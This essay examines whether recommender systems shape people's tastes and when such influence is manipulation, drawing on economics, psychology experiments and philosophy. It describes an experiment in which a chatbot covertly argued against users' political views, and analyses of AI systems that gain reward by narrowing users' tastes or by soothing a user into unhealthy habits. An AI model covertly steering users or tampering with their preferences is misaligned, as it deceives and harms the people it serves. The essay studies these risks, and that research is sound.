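Stigler and Becker explain habit as a way to save on searching. If a search costs C, the item's price is p, and an old choice becomes worse value by a fraction δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is roughly √(2C/δp). If a search costs £1 in time and effort, the item costs £10 and δ is 2%, a shopper should search about every three purchases. A recommender that cut the cost of searching to 10p would make it worth searching every time, so by this reasoning good recommendations should weaken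 habits.

They treat advertising as a source of knowledge, "real or fancied", so in their view even someone who believes a false advertisement still has the same tastes. They also list fashionable clothing among the things that bring social prestige. A shopper who buys the green a forecaster predicted may want prestige just as much as she did last year, and may only have learned that green now provides it.

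### Preferences that people construct when asked

Many psychologists doubt that people have a settled taste for every choice they face. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes evidence that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it. Equivalent ways of asking often get different answers, which shouldn't happen if people are reporting a preference they already had.

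The best-known examples come from experiments that Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in the early 1970s. They offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a big win. Many people chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second. People seem to pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they set a price.

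The viewers whose ratings drifted towards a false prediction may also have been constructing a preference, but constructed preferences may not last. Simon et al. (2008) studied how people's preferences change while they make a decision. For example, someone leaning towards a job with a long commute may start to mind commuting less. The changes disappeared within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A researcher who surveys people straight after a recommendation could therefore record a change that soon disappears.

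### Whether data could decide between these views

Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. A critic in Mises Daily objects that they have defined their terms so that tastes can never change. Someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and prefers vanilla this year would ordinarily say her taste had changed, but Stigler and Becker can always say she has built up more vanilla capital.

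The critic is right about the general thesis, since no listening record could rule it out, but evidence could rule out narrower versions. If the rock fan has become more skilled at listening to the guitarist, she should also be able to tell his recordings apart and get more out of similar musicians. If she likes him more but shows no other sign of skill, then saying she has become more skilled only means that she likes him more.

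*Demand*, a chapter on the economics of the arts, mentions Louis Lévy-Garboua and Claude Montmarquette's rival account, "learning by consuming", in which people discover through experience tastes they already had. Growing skill should make people enjoy a kind of music more on average, whereas people discovering their tastes should be disappointed about as often as they are pleasantly surprised, provided their first guesses weren't too pessimistic or too optimistic overall.

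Researchers can also test whether a preference is settled by asking about it in several ways on several days and seeing whether the answers agree. Most people probably have some settled preferences and some unsettled ones. A man may know exactly how he likes his coffee but have no preference between two podcasts he has never heard, and a recommender is likely to have more influence on which podcast he prefers than on how he likes his coffee.

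### Liking what is familiar

The most direct evidence that exposure can change liking comes from laboratory experiments. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that people rated made-up words and Chinese-style characters more favourably the more often they had seen them. He called this the mere exposure effect because people received no reward and no new information about the items.

A later experiment makes it hard to explain the effect as a skill, in which people learn to appreciate what they see. In 1980 William Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc showed people irregular shapes for about a thousandth of a second each. The participants could not tell afterwards which shapes they had seen, but when they had to choose the one they liked better from a pair, about 60% of the time they chose the one they had seen.

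In music, the effect has limits. *Familiarizing with Music* (Moscati, Afchar and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which people's liking for music rose with familiarity, then peaked and fell. How closely people listen also seems to matter. Karl Szpunar, Glenn Schellenberg and Patricia Pliner found in 2004 that liking for realistic music rose and then fell when people concentrated on it, but kept rising when it played in the background. If this holds outside the laboratory, a song on a study playlist may grow on people for longer than one they listen to closely.

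These experiments show changes in liking, which listening records can't. But they mostly use brief exposures and measure liking soon afterwards, so they provide little evidence about whether a month of recommendations would still affect liking a year later. A listener may also come to like the guitarist more without preferring him to the bands she already loves.

### What film recommendations changed

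The MovieLens field experiment gives the clearest evidence on the role of information. For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films that the site predicted the user would like most and randomly divided them into three equal groups. The site recommended films only from the first group. A survey showed users the titles and posters of films from the first two groups and asked how highly they expected to rate each film and how sure they were. Films in the third group were neither recommended nor included in the survey.

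*The Economics of Recommender Systems* reports that over about six months in 2021, MovieLens users watched about 1.2% of the films that the site neither recommended nor included in the survey, 1.4% of those that appeared only in the survey and roughly 3% of those it recommended. (These figures exclude films that were never likely to come up.) Reminding people that a film existed therefore had only a small effect. Convenience is unlikely to explain the rest of the increase, because users can't watch films on MovieLens and had to go elsewhere.

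On average, recommending a film had no detectable effect on users' expectations. It had a small effect when users had been very unsure about the film. For the films they were least sure about, the estimates imply that a recommendation moved expected ratings about a twentieth of a star closer to the site's prediction. The true effect may be larger, because users who were convinced by a recommendation watched the film and no longer had an expectation to record. Users were also much more likely to open a film's details page when it was recommended (nearly 6%, compared with 1.2% when it wasn't).

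Watching a film also made users more certain how much they would enjoy similar films. This could easily look like a change of taste. A woman who watches one Korean thriller on a site's recommendation and then five more may like thrillers no more than before, but be more confident that she will enjoy the Korean ones. The experiment supports the idea that providing information is an important way recommendations affect choices, but its main results don't test whether anyone's taste changed.

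### Listening over months

Records from streaming services cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. Moscati and colleagues combined listening data from Deezer, a French music service, with a survey of users' interest in unfamiliar styles. They grouped songs by how often users put them in the same playlists, and counted a group as new to a listener if she had played nothing from it in her first six months of data.

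Listeners tended to start exploring a new group of songs with ones that were more popular and less typical than the rest, then moved towards less popular, more typical ones. For example, someone new to jazz might begin with a famous crossover hit and reach long improvisations later.

Stigler and Becker would expect this pattern, since a beginner lacks the skill to enjoy difficult music. But it would also appear if listeners were discovering a taste they already had, if their tastes were changing, or if the recommender usually offered newcomers the hits first. A group that is new in Deezer's records may also be familiar to the listener, who could have played jazz on CD for twenty years. People still listened to a greater variety of music six months after they started streaming, but this does not show that their tastes had changed, since unfamiliar music was still free to try.

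### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

Researchers have run more randomised experiments on political opinions than on taste. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site suggested four others. For a random half of participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, compared with two for the rest.

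The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. They raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12. The researchers measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and could reliably have detected shifts of 0.02 to 0.04, but most comparisons showed no effect. The exceptions were two small shifts in a conservative direction, of 0.03 and 0.05, both in the same experiment.

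However, the difference in viewing was small. Over four choices, 6 to 12 percentage points is between a quarter and a half of one video per person, which is unlikely to change many minds. Assigning the first video had a clearer effect. When suggestions were slanted, moderates assigned a conservative first video ended up slightly more conservative than those assigned a liberal one.

In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage instead of choosing what to watch. The series either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme throughout. Which series they watched made no detectable difference to their opinions, although almost 90% said they had learned something new.

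Participants watched for about 23 minutes on average and answered questions straight afterwards. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also mention a longer experiment by Muhammad Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led these users to watch more balanced news, but the researchers detected no effect on their attitudes.

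### Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a longer and more direct attempt at influence. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

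Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero in this sample. A finer scale based on three questions showed a small effect of 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, and by 0.36 standard deviations on the finer scale.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. But the estimated effect on people who did see the argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical covert conversation contained about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in an open one.

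Timing may also explain some of the gap. The researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation, but some participants had last heard the covert argument weeks before its effect was measured. The covert effect was nearly three times the average among participants who had an opening for the argument in the final day, though this comparison wasn't randomized and the researchers made it after seeing the data. Nobody measured how much of the 21-point effect remained a month later.

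Other evidence suggests that some persuasion lasts for weeks. In an earlier part of the same experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to some of them. Three weeks later, about 60% of the effect on their views remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that AI could strengthen those beliefs.

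### From opinions to tastes

The chatbot experiment suggests that an effect researchers measure just after people have paid close attention to something may be much larger than the effect in ordinary use. This applies to research on taste, such as laboratory studies of star ratings, as well as to studies of political argument.

However, the 1-point figure doesn't apply to recommenders. The chatbot had to wait for someone to mention money or work, but a music service recommends songs every time a listener opens the app. The chatbot also argued against what people already thought, while a recommender usually suggests something close to what they already like. And people can try a song in three minutes and replay it many times if they enjoy it, but they can't try a basic income that way.

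For these reasons, recommendations could well affect tastes more than covert arguments affected opinions. The 21-point figure is also weak evidence about taste, because an argument can give someone reasons to support a policy but can't easily make her enjoy a guitarist.

### What nobody has measured

Researchers have followed the effects of recommendations for minutes, weeks and sometimes months, but apparently no experiment has tracked their effects on taste for years. Small effects might add up over a decade, or they might fade as people tire of what has become familiar. Weekly surveys in the chatbot experiment gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing, but eight weeks is a short time, and most participants saw the argument only a few times, if at all.

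Researchers also don't seem to have a good measurement of how recommenders affect people who grew up with them. Stigler and Becker's theory predicts that a new environment will change young people's behaviour most, because they have built up less skill in enjoying older things and have more years to use any new skill. Someone who was 13 when Spotify introduced Discover Weekly in 2015 is now about 24. Comparing her with her parents at the same age wouldn't isolate the effect of recommenders, because her parents had to pay for each album and heard whatever the radio stations played.

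A service could keep a random group of new users on a version without personal recommendations for five years. Many would probably leave, and the rest would still get recommendations from other apps and from friends who use them. The experiment would also miss any effect on the music itself. If songwriters shorten their introductions because recommenders favour songs that people don't skip, both groups will hear shorter introductions, and both may come to like them.

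## When shaping a taste is manipulation

Even if a recommender taught a listener to like songs with short introductions, that wouldn't show that anyone had wronged her, because people also learn tastes from parents, teachers and friends. Economists debated a similar question about advertising around 1960.

### Where wants come from

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect*, argued that the common defence of economic growth, that it makes people better off by producing more of the goods they want, fails if producers also create the wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a new passion, such as for silk shirts or orange squash. Anyone who found him these goods would deserve praise. But if the man had raised the demons himself, and his efforts to satisfy them only stirred them up, he might be better off with fewer demons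 than with more goods.

Galbraith thought rich societies resembled the second case. Companies create wants directly through advertising, which cost about $10bn in the United States in 1956. They also create wants indirectly, because people come to want what their neighbours have. He took the need for advertising as evidence that these wants were not very urgent, since nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food.

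In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Friedrich Hayek replied that the conclusion doesn't follow. Apart from food, shelter and sex, he argued, people learn to want nearly everything by seeing others enjoy it. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and he had learned his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope from others. Schools deliberately teach children to enjoy literature. If being taught made a want unimportant, he reasoned, the love of literature would be unimportant too.

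Hayek is right that a want's origin doesn't discredit it. But Galbraith's demons also raise the question of whether a person is better off having a want and satisfying it than never having the want. Suppose an advertisement makes a woman ashamed of last year's coat. She spends £80 on a coral one and ends up exactly as content as she was before the advertisement, so she is £80 worse off. A friend who teaches her to enjoy jazz also gives her a new want, but she gains a pleasure she didn't have before.

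Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what people want. He thought none could, because each producer competes with many others, people copy their neighbours more than they obey advertisements, and every consumer can still choose among all the offers. Whether producers have this power is an empirical question, and performative power is one way to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics vastly overestimate the power of advertising. Recommenders weaken Hayek's argument about consumer choice, since they largely determine which offers a person notices. However, the evidence that recommendations change choices is much better than the evidence that they determine tastes.

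Causing a taste is therefore not enough for manipulation, and it isn't necessary either. A salesman who lies about a record to sell it manipulates the buyer, even if her taste stays the same.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is hard to define without including every influence that is neither an argument nor a threat.

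Manipulation is harder to identify when an influence changes someone's tastes. If a woman wants to get fit, we can ask whether an influence helped her do so. But if it changes what she wants, judging it by her goals means first choosing between the old ones and the new ones. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, a forum post about designing AI that avoids manipulating people, describes the distinction between good and bad ways of changing someone's goals as an unsolved problem.

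*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. In this definition, an influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. For example, a music service might notice that a listener spends more when she is lonely, and secretly time its offers for those moments.

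The best counterexamples to the hidden-influence account are influences that people can see. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes Zaire, an expert in online marketing who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She hadn't planned to have children, and she knows exactly why she is seeing the advertisements, but they still make her doubt her plans. Klenk thinks this is manipulation. He also objects that the account counts a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride as a manipulator only if the buyer fails to notice, when it should depend on what the salesman does.

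A defender of the account can reply that Zaire recognizes the influence, so if she gives in, she has only acted on a bad reason. That seems plausible for one advertisement but less so for hundreds that target the same doubt. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, take a middle position. They treat covertness as a good warning sign of manipulation but not its definition, because some emotional manipulation, such as a guilt trip, doesn't depend on being covert.

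**Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions.** *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention can also fall short, if someone dwells on a detail that hardly matters to her choice. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls Noggle's account "influencer-centered" because it depends on what the influencer regards as faulty. On this account, a critic who sincerely thinks a dull singer is a genius doesn't manipulate his readers by praising her.

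Peer pressure is difficult for this account. Teenagers who tease a friend until she gives up folk music may not have misled her, since she may be right that they will stop inviting her to parties if she keeps listening to it. Noggle later widened his theory, and *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026) discusses its main elements. In the wider version, a manipulator induces a mistake, and giving in to pressure against one's better judgement counts as a mistake. But the girl may have sensibly decided that she cares more about her friends than about folk music. In that case she has made no mistake, although the teasing still looks manipulative.

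**Bypassing reflection.** In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), Sunstein calls an action manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he describes manipulation as influence that doesn't respect this capacity, and accepts that no single definition covers every case. A shop that shows a false countdown clock so that customers won't stop to think would be manipulative under either definition.

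Many harmless influences also do little to engage reflection. People dress up for job interviews, though one smart outfit is almost no evidence of how they will work. A gruesome film about texting while driving may contain no new information, but few people would call it manipulative. Music rarely prompts deliberation. Sunstein can reply that these influences leave people enough room to reflect, but it is hard to decide how much is enough without already having a view about which influences are acceptable.

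**Carelessness about reasons.** On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively if he aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method and doesn't care whether that method reveals to her any reasons for doing so. He need not hide anything or think that she has no such reasons. By this standard, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if its designers only wanted people to use the app more, and so would have sent the same reminders even if these gave users no reason to meditate.

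Klenk's definition covers a great deal of ordinary behaviour. It probably makes manipulators of a shopkeeper who burns vanilla candles because customers then stay longer and a parent who distracts a toddler with a toy. Klenk accepts this. He uses "manipulation" as a neutral word and leaves the question of when it is wrong to a separate argument. His account handles the visible cases well, but a critic who uses it to call a recommender manipulative still has to show that the manipulation is wrong.

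Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen argues that influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble clear cases, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem.

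### How software without intentions could manipulate

Philosophers developed these accounts mostly with people in mind, and several of the accounts depend on what someone intends or cares about. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) identifies four questions that researchers can also ask about software: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm.

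A system has an incentive to change someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a causal diagram, with arrows from the system's actions to the things they affect, and from those to its reward. In the earlier football example, one path to the reward runs through the viewer's taste. A system with such an incentive may still not act on it, for example because it has too little data to learn that changing the person would increase its reward.

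To judge intent, Carroll and colleagues ask whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system doesn't need feelings or consciousness. One test they discuss, which works much like Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of user tampering, is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. If a recommender stops narrowing people's tastes once this no longer increases viewing, it was probably narrowing them to increase viewing. Otherwise, the narrowing may be an accident of how it sorts videos.

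Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of the strategies a system uses to change her. Researchers can't measure it simply by asking whether she is aware of them, because she may misunderstand the system, and the question may prompt her to say yes. Even the engineers may not know which strategies their software has learned.

Harm is the most contested of the four. One proposal is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. This requires a baseline for comparison, and people with different values will choose different baselines.

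Carroll and colleagues don't combine the four factors (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) into a definition of manipulation. A system that chose actions at random could do something highly manipulative without any incentive to do so. A definition without intent would count a system as a manipulator even if it did something covert and harmful only once, while trying out random options. Including intent would require a way to measure it, and researchers haven't agreed on one.

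The lack of intent matters most when software finds a manipulative design by trial and error. An algorithm that tests thousands of page layouts and keeps whichever makes people stay longest could easily arrive at one we would call manipulative if a designer had drawn it. One response is that this isn't manipulation because manipulation requires intent, and another is that manipulation never required intent. Some philosophers say the software manipulates people only in a looser sense, and others blame the designer for not taking enough care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several ways to attribute intent to an AI system, including its designers' aims, the product's purpose and the effects someone could have foreseen, much as in negligence law.

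It seems most useful to judge the company, because it can test how its system affects people and change it. That judgement can depend on what its staff know. A video service may be careless if nobody there realises that its recommender is narrowing viewers' tastes. If an engineer then reports this and managers keep the system because it increases viewing, the company is influencing people deliberately.

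### Five test cases

The accounts are easier to compare using detailed cases. A man plays jazz records for a friend for months and tells her what to listen for, partly because he wants company at concerts. A forecasting firm sincerely announces that coral will be next year's colour, but doesn't mention that it also sells services to coral dye suppliers. A record label secretly pays for a place on a playlist that listeners believe editors chose on merit. A video service predicts that a viewer will give one of its own films three stars, but shows her a prediction of four and a half. A recommender gets more reward by gradually narrowing a viewer's tastes, although nobody at the company planned or noticed this.

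Applying each account's condition as literally as possible gives these verdicts:

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty beliefs, desires or emotions | Bypassing reflection | Carelessness about reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend who teaches you to like jazz | No | No | No | No |
| Forecaster that sells to the trend's suppliers | Only if readers couldn't easily find out | No, if it is sincere | Probably not | Depends on why it published |
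| Undisclosed paid playlist slot | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberately inflated predicted rating | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommender that gains by narrowing tastes | Not unless someone intends it | No | Probably | Probably |

The friend is not manipulating her on any of the four accounts. He has an incentive and an intent to change her taste, both of which Carroll and colleagues ask about, but she knows what he is doing, and he picks records that let her hear what is good about the music. If he falsely told her that her favourite singer had grown up on jazz, he would probably be manipulating her on all four accounts, even if she ended up loving jazz just as much.

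All the accounts condemn the inflated rating. The viewer sees the stars but doesn't know that the service has changed them, and the false number replaces evidence she could have weighed. In the laboratory studies, false ratings shifted what people said they liked, though inflated ones did so less reliably than low ones. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender algorithm usually can't inflate the ratings a service displays, so the responsibility here lies with people. An honest error of the same size would not be manipulation, though it would mislead the viewer just as much.

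Only Noggle's account leaves doubt about whether the paid slot is manipulation, because the label and the service may not be trying to make anyone believe anything. They may just want plays, and find it convenient that listeners assume an editor liked the song. There is no such doubt if the playlist is titled "Our Editors' Favourites".

This case also shows that manipulation need not be harmful. A listener who discovers one song she loves is probably better off, but she may still have a minor complaint that the service used her trust for a purpose it hid from her. Many philosophers think that people can be wronged in this way without being worse off, as when a teacher tricks a student into taking a course that turns out to be good for her. Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. On her view, the listener has even this complaint only if the payment infringed some other right,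 such as a right to honest dealing from a company she pays.

The accounts differ on the forecaster partly because they differ on what has to be hidden for something to count as manipulation. Anyone can see that a published forecast might influence fashion, but the forecaster's interest in selling coral is hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which tests a way to warn chatbot users of manipulation, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. If we applied the same idea to people, an undisclosed interest would count for more. On Noggle's account, the answer depends on whether the forecaster is sincere. On Klenk's, it depends on whether the forecaster published the forecast because it gives shoppers a reason to buy coral, such as matching what others will wear, or would have published anything that sold dye.

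The forecaster's conduct looks more like an undisclosed conflict of interest than clear manipulation. It could remove most of the objection by naming its clients, whereas a false rating would become useless if whoever issued it admitted it was false.

The recommender that narrows a viewer's taste divides the accounts most sharply, because they disagree about whether manipulation needs a manipulator. On Noggle's account it isn't manipulation, because nobody is trying to give the viewer a faulty desire. The influence is hidden from her, but on a natural reading of the hidden-influence account, someone has to intend to hide it. Sunstein's definition concerns how the influence affects her capacity to reflect, so a gradual change she never has a chance to consider could count. Klenk's condition probably applies too, because the company wanted her to watch more and didn't care whether she had reason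 to. Strictly, though, the company was careless only about her viewing time, since it had no aim concerning the breadth of her taste.

This recommender meets two of Carroll and colleagues' criteria for manipulation, because it has an incentive to influence the viewer's tastes and does so covertly. Engineers could test for intent by changing whether narrow tastes increase the recommender's reward and seeing whether it still narrows them. It is harder to decide whether the viewer is harmed, because someone who drops everything else for football may have lost a richer life or found what she enjoys most.

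People may also call a taste manipulated just because they dislike it. Sarah Skwire suggested that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller did something similar in *Phishing for Phools* (2015), calling some sales practices manipulative because they found the resulting purchases irrational. Someone who objects to the recommender can test for this bias by asking whether they would still object if it had narrowed the viewer's taste to opera.

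### Consent

Users of a streaming service chose to sign up, and many want it to influence what they hear. Consent can affect whether influence is manipulative. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence is persuasion, not manipulation, if a person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it. They give the example of someone who asks a recommender to get her to learn more mathematics. A system that chose exercises to change what students believe about fractions would have an incentive to influence them, but it would be useless if it had no effect on them.

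A person agrees only to what she understands. A listener who signs up for songs that match her taste hasn't agreed to hear songs because a label paid to promote them, and nobody would knowingly rely on a false rating. Medical ethicists commonly hold that manipulation can make consent invalid. If so, a company that gets a user's agreement through deceptive design can't cite that agreement as proof that the design is acceptable.

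It is not obvious how much a user has to understand before she can agree to let a recommender shape her taste. She can't read the model's billions of parameters and doesn't need to, just as a patient can agree to an operation without learning surgery. A reasonable minimum would be to know roughly what the system rewards, whose money affects the ranking and whether it is likely to change what she wants.

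Consent to a change of taste is also hard to judge, because the person may want different things before and after it. Someone who has never enjoyed jazz can't fully judge in advance whether to become a jazz lover. She may approve afterwards, but her approval may be a result of the change. A viewer whose tastes had narrowed might approve for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people both what influence they want and, once a change has happened, whether they approve of it. Saying yes both times is better evidence of consent than either answer alone, but it isn't proof, since platforms have an interest in which answers they get.

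### The freedom to leave

A listener who dislikes a service's recommendations can cancel, search for songs herself or buy records. Good alternatives reduce a company's performative power, and Hayek's argument partly depends on people having them.

The ability to leave is a better defence against coercion than against manipulation. A listener who doesn't know about a paid slot won't cancel because of it. If the influence has changed her taste, she may also prefer the service that changed it. Her staying is therefore weak evidence that she wouldn't object if she knew.

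Some people stay even though they object. *Manipulation and the AI Act* describes users whom a platform's design keeps watching when they don't want to. What they lose in one evening may be trivial, such as not doing the laundry, but over time the scrolling can add up to years. In *Epilogue* (2025), Sunstein also mentions people who buy goods they wish did not exist. A teenager might prefer that nobody used a video app, but still use it because her friends do and she would miss their jokes. Her choice to stay shows that using the app is better for her than being the only one without it, but not that she is glad it exists.

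### Something has to come first

If influence is unavoidable, it may seem unfair to call it manipulation. A playlist must start with some song, and a page of search results must put some result first. People defend nudges, which are small changes to how someone presents a choice, on similar grounds. A cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level, and a surgeon who gives both the survival rate and the death rate of an operation has to give one first.

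The *Stanford Encyclopedia* answers with an example. Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway train. But just before the door closes, Jones deliberately bumps out a passenger who is on the way to an interview for the same job. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse this bump. Similarly, some song had to be first on the playlist, but that doesn't excuse choosing one because its label secretly paid.

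The point that influence is unavoidable does refute the view that all influence is manipulation. Most rankings are less like Jones's shove than like a passenger having to stand somewhere and trying not to block the door. So it makes more sense to ask why a service chose one order over another. It might order songs randomly, by how much it expects the listener to enjoy them, by how long they will keep her in the app, or by how much labels have paid. All of these orders influence her, but only some depend on a purpose she would want to know about.

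The objection is also weaker for changes in taste than for changes in choice. A service can't avoid affecting what someone plays tonight, but it doesn't have to reward its software for changing what they will like next year.

### What AI adds to a trend forecast

Much of what people dislike about recommenders also applies to trend forecasters and older media. Forecasters and streaming services both make money from influence, can make their own predictions come true, and benefit when people want what others seem to want. Payola is much older than streaming, and older media also reached millions of people and taught them tastes they didn't have. If any one of these were enough to make something manipulation, manipulation would be as common in fashion magazines as in recommenders.

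Personalisation is a real difference because it lets a recommender respond to one person's habits and weaknesses. The simulated chatbot that gave harmful encouragement to only 2% of users shows how selective this could be. But a good friend also adapts his suggestions to the person, which is largely why they are good. Personalisation makes it easier to help or exploit someone, so it is a reason to look closely at what the system rewards.

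Recommenders give people less time for second thoughts than trend forecasts do. Someone who reads in December that coral will be in fashion has weeks or months to decide that she hates it, whereas autoplay starts the next video within seconds. Recommenders also learn faster, since they can respond to a skipped song before the next one starts, while a forecaster has to wait until the season ends to compare its predictions with sales.

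A recommender's influence is also more private. *Sardine Girl Summer*, an Irish Times column about AI and clothes (O'Dwyer, 2026), discusses the idea that taste was never entirely our own, but that people could once tell whom they had borrowed it from. A magazine's readers can laugh together at its forecast, and a journalist can check it a year later. But only one person sees a particular feed, so nobody else is likely to notice that it has changed, and outside researchers need something like a browser extension to study it. This privacy weakens Hayek's argument, because he expected the example of other consumers to offset pressure from any one producer. Other people can't offset an influence they don't know about, and a service can choose which other people a user sees.

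The most important difference is that a recommender can optimise against an individual. A forecaster never finds out that a particular woman resisted the colour coral, and wouldn't change the next forecast because of her. A recommender records her refusal and can try other approaches, then keep whatever works. This makes it more helpful when its reward matches what she wants. But if she wants to go to bed and the system is rewarded for every extra video, each attempt to resist gives it more information about how to keep her watching.

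Friends and salesmen can do this too, but they get tired, and most of them have some sense of when to stop. A recommender has no such limit unless its designers add one. This is also why Klenk's idea of carelessness fits software better than the idea of deliberate scheming. He suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to aim at revealing reasons, because they couldn't understand what a reason was. Today's chatbots can explain reasons at length, which makes that argument less convincing. But a system might give good reasons only because its training rewards them, and that training may favour bad reasons as soon as they work better.

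## How designers and laws can limit the shaping of tastes

To stop a recommender from changing someone's taste too much, its designers first have to choose a baseline, the set of preferences they judge the change against. Suppose a woman who loves pop joins a music service that recommends more and more opera, and after a year she prefers opera. The table gives invented scores out of ten for a month of each kind of music.

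| Baseline | Pop | Opera | Was it good to lead her to opera? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her earlier preferences | 7 | 2 | No |
| Her later preferences | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| The preferences she would have had without the service | 6 | 4 | No, but by a smaller margin |
| The preferences she endorses on reflection | Depends | Depends | Only if she wants to be someone who loves opera |

### Where each baseline fails

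Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out what an AI system would do under baselines like these. They write θ for a person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ for the scores she gives to events while in that state. The system's actions can change θ, so anyone who adds up her scores over time has to decide which θ to use. They can score every event using her starting state, θ₀, which judges by her earlier preferences, or using her final state, which judges by her later ones.

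A service can't alter a user's earlier preferences, which is an advantage of judging its recommendations by them. But if a friend introduced a pop fan to opera, the service would try to lead her back to pop, a problem that Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Serving earlier preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him at it despite his misery.

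Judging a system by people's later preferences has the opposite fault, because any change looks good if it leaves people easy to please. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her worries about her health than when it encourages good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

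Recommenders trained for long-term engagement usually score each moment by the person's taste at that moment, which is why the long-term system in the football example would turn a viewer into a fan. Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for people who have two possible tastes and can't return to the first after switching. If the second taste brings a higher average score, a recommender with a long enough planning horizon always scores higher overall by causing the switch.

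The third baseline, what she would have liked without the service, allows for ordinary change in her tastes, but nobody can observe it. It also isn't clear what "without the service" means when her friends and the radio stations use recommenders too. And it may be a poor standard, because if she would have drifted into music that bored her, a service held to this baseline would have no reason to help her find something better.

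Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue for the fourth baseline. Meta-preferences are preferences about one's own preferences. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, and one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their tastes change. The pop fan might be glad to learn to love opera from great recordings but object if a label had paid to bring about the change.

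Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change a user and ask her permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers what to expect. It could also show her the tastes it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her correct them. They admit that a recommender could get around this by changing her meta-preferences first and then getting her permission honestly. Asking about every song would also be tiresome, and people may make up an answer on the spot, as they do with other preferences.

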